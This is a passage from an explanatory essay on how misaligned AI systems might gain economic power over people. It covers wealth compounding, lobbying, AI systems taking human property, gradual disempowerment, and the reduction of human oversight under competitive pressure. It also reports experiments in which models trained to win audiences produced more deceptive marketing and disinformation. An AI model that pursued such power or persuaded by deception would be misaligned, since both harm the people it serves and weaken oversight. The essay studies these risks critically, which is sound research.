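A large capability lead removes the delay. If the AI's wealth grows 300 percentage points faster than everyone else's, it multiplies about twentyfold each year relative to theirs, and people would have two years to respond instead of two centuries. Growth that fast is possible only if the AI can do valuable things that nobody else can copy.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the advantage stays constant. Even the Medallion fund could not keep reinvesting its profits at the same return. The formula also assumes that the AI keeps its legal title and spends nothing on defending itself, that nobody taxes it more heavily than others, and that other owners don't change their behaviour. An AI may need more or less than half of the world's wealth to dominate, depending on what governments do.

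Other owners could copy the AI by saving more. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a more general idea, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. If so, people who own 99.9 percent of the wealth should be able to keep most of it. Christiano accepts that an AI which cares more about the distant future may gain a one-time advantage.

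In the comments, Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes and cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, so an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans for its own goals. Christiano replies that the user need not work out the strategy, because they can tell the AI to make money and keep them in control of the money, rather than tell it to start a car company. But he also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

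In a later talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive such a contest even if developers solved alignment. Owners who want to create beauty or reduce suffering have to use some of their resources to do so, while "locust-like" owners who care only about growth can reinvest everything.

### Many AI systems with small shares

The wealth formula gives the same result for one AI that owns 0.1 percent of the world's wealth as for a thousand AIs that together own 0.1 percent. Dividing the surplus among many systems keeps each of them small, but it doesn't slow the growth of their combined share.

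Carlsmith argues that the main danger is that nearly all humans lose power permanently, whether to one AI system or to many. Chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. In the same way, many misaligned systems of similar ability could compete with one another and still leave people powerless.

Carlsmith considers the human position "tenuous" if almost all of the most capable systems are seeking power in misaligned ways and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. If only one AI bookkeeper in a thousand is misaligned, the other 999 compete with it for clients and can also help people detect and resist it. Competition still limits what each one earns if all thousand are misaligned, but people can no longer count on any of them for that help.

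If competing AI systems each wanted weaker limits on what AI systems may own, they could all lobby for the same law for their own reasons, as fierce rivals in human industries often do. They would not need to share a goal or plan together, the way copies of one model might.

Money is also only one of eleven factors that Carlsmith lists as relevant to an AI's bid for power. The others include hacking, computing power, control of automated factories, social influence and the ability to coordinate. Some of these depend on money, but a system can gain social influence just by being useful to many people at a low price. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. But he expects the world to have much better defences by then, some of them using AI, and thinks misaligned systems may often get in each other's way.

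*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI respects human property. People and AI systems both accumulate capital, but the AI economy grows faster, so the human economy's share gradually vanishes. Inequality among people could remain fairly limited, because the benefits of faster growth would go to AI.

That outcome is peaceful only while AI systems continue to respect human property. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that they would not, even if Hanson is right that no single project will leap ahead. Farmers took land from nomads by force, and English landowners enclosed the commons when more efficient farming made enclosure profitable. Hanson answers that AI systems would leave people's property alone for fear of starting a wider fight over resources among themselves. The post replies that AI systems would gain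 much less by robbing each other than by robbing people, since they can share improvements with each other but not with people.

Parliament authorized many of the English enclosures, so the commoners lost their rights by law. People could also lose their land legally in an AI economy, for example through a land tax that only the most efficient users could afford. Hanson's answer is more convincing if each AI expects newer models to overtake it, because a rule that lets the strong take from the weak would then threaten that AI's property too.

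### Losing ground when no AI wins

People could also lose influence without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Workers spend their wages on what they want, and businesses produce it. If AI does the work, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to produce for them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

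In a milder version of this future, people live well on investments or state payments, while almost all economic activity serves the needs of AI systems. In a harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford basic necessities even though the economy is very rich.

Thin margins don't prevent either version and could speed up the change. The competition that keeps profits low for AI bookkeeping services also pushes human bookkeepers' pay down towards the cost of computing. It makes bookkeeping cheaper for everyone who still has an income. But if AI businesses earn almost no profit, governments can't raise much by taxing those profits, and will have to tax chips, land or spending to support people who have lost their wages.

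*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need chip factories, power stations and investors, and people who are losing their livelihoods can still vote, strike and refuse planning permission.

People can rely on AI without permanently losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. A company that uses AI for all its bookkeeping still has that ability if it can replace the AI next month.

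### When rivalry restrains predation

Competition between AI systems might also protect people directly. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that wants resources and doesn't care about human welfare. If governments can punish it, and letting it steal would leave people worse off than punishing it would, it trades with people instead of stealing from them. Thompson then supposes that no government is strong enough to punish it, but that several such systems each control a territory and people can move between territories.

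The local system can take everything people produce, or take only part so that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets each year after people have fled, and *T* what it gets each year by taking only part. With δ again standing for the value today of a dollar next year, restraint pays if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose the system earns 100 in the first year and 20 a year afterwards if it takes everything, but 60 every year if it holds back. It holds back if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. At an interest rate of 5 percent, δ is about 0.95, so the system leaves people enough to make them stay.

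Whether restraint pays depends on people being able to leave and take their productive capacity with them. If so few can leave that the system still gets 55 a year, δ has to be at least 0.89. If it still gets 60, restraint never pays. People also need somewhere better to go, because leaving gains them nothing if every rival takes everything too.

The system must also be patient, and Thompson expects it to be because software has no natural lifespan. Rivalry gives people somewhere to flee, but it can also make each system take more by shortening the time it expects to stay in control. If a system has an even chance of losing its territory within a year, its discount factor δ falls from 0.95 to 0.48, and it takes everything. Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make them more predatory.

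If the systems collude or one of them dominates, people cannot escape by switching to another. Thompson finds that even then, a patient ruler would restrain itself, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. Even a system with a single chance to steal might pay for goods in advance if people otherwise refused to produce more than they needed to survive. The worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the systems nor leave them, and the systems are also impatient.

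All of these results depend on human work remaining valuable to the AI. Thompson argues that it would, because a superintelligence could leave simple tasks to people and use its computing power for harder ones. But people also need land, food and energy, and the AI's patience protects them only while they produce more for it than machines would with the same resources. If machines would yield 70 a year and people can provide only 60, patience gives the AI even more reason to replace them.

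Even in the good case, people give up part of their output every year and have no say in how much. The model gives some reason to expect them to survive under rival superintelligences, but it assumes that people have already lost power.

### Pressure to delegate more and check less

Competition may also make misaligned systems more likely to gain influence. According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that insist on strict human oversight could lose out to rivals that let AI make decisions, because those rivals would act faster and at lower cost.

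For the bookkeeping business, a monthly human check that costs $2 per client would use up the entire normal return, and clients who can't see the benefit won't pay $22 instead of $20. A monopolist charging $95 could easily afford the check but would have no rival forcing it to pay for one.

If the check prevented $3 of losses that the business would otherwise have to cover, competition would favour it. The danger is greatest when somebody else bears the loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deploying AI without verifying its work can then be rational for each company even though it harms everyone. Two AIs may have the same blind spots, so using one to check the other is a risky shortcut. Shared verification systems and properly priced liability could counter the problem.

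Carlsmith describes how one developer's risk-taking can push its rivals to take more risk, which puts more pressure on the original developer. But he notes that drug companies also compete hard to be first, and that this hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, legal liability and the market itself may have set a high enough minimum standard. Whether thin margins lead to careless use of AI therefore depends partly on the law.

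*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the most direct experiments on competition and honesty. El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches and the reasoning behind them. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements and social media posts, then used GPT-4o to check the models' output on new material for false or harmful content.

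In their summary, a 6.3 percent increase in sales comes with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share comes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent increase in engagement comes with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The table pairs each gain with the same model's rate of false content. The sales figures come from two training methods, and the election figures from two models. Each gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%, so the gains do not measure actual sales or votes.

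| Task, model and training | Gain over untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
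| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in every 1,024. That is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model, in which the deception rate ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 percent. The large increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much harder to dismiss, but Llama's fell on the same task.

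Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one case, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, the results were weaker. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6 percent.

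Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests the gain in persuasiveness was real, but not that the false claims caused it. Real customers can return a product and leave a bad review, whereas the simulated ones never found out that a pitch was false.

The experiments show that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest. They don't show that more competition has this effect, because a monopolist would also want persuasive advertising. To test that, researchers could vary the number of rival sellers, let customers discover false claims, and compare how often the trained models lie.
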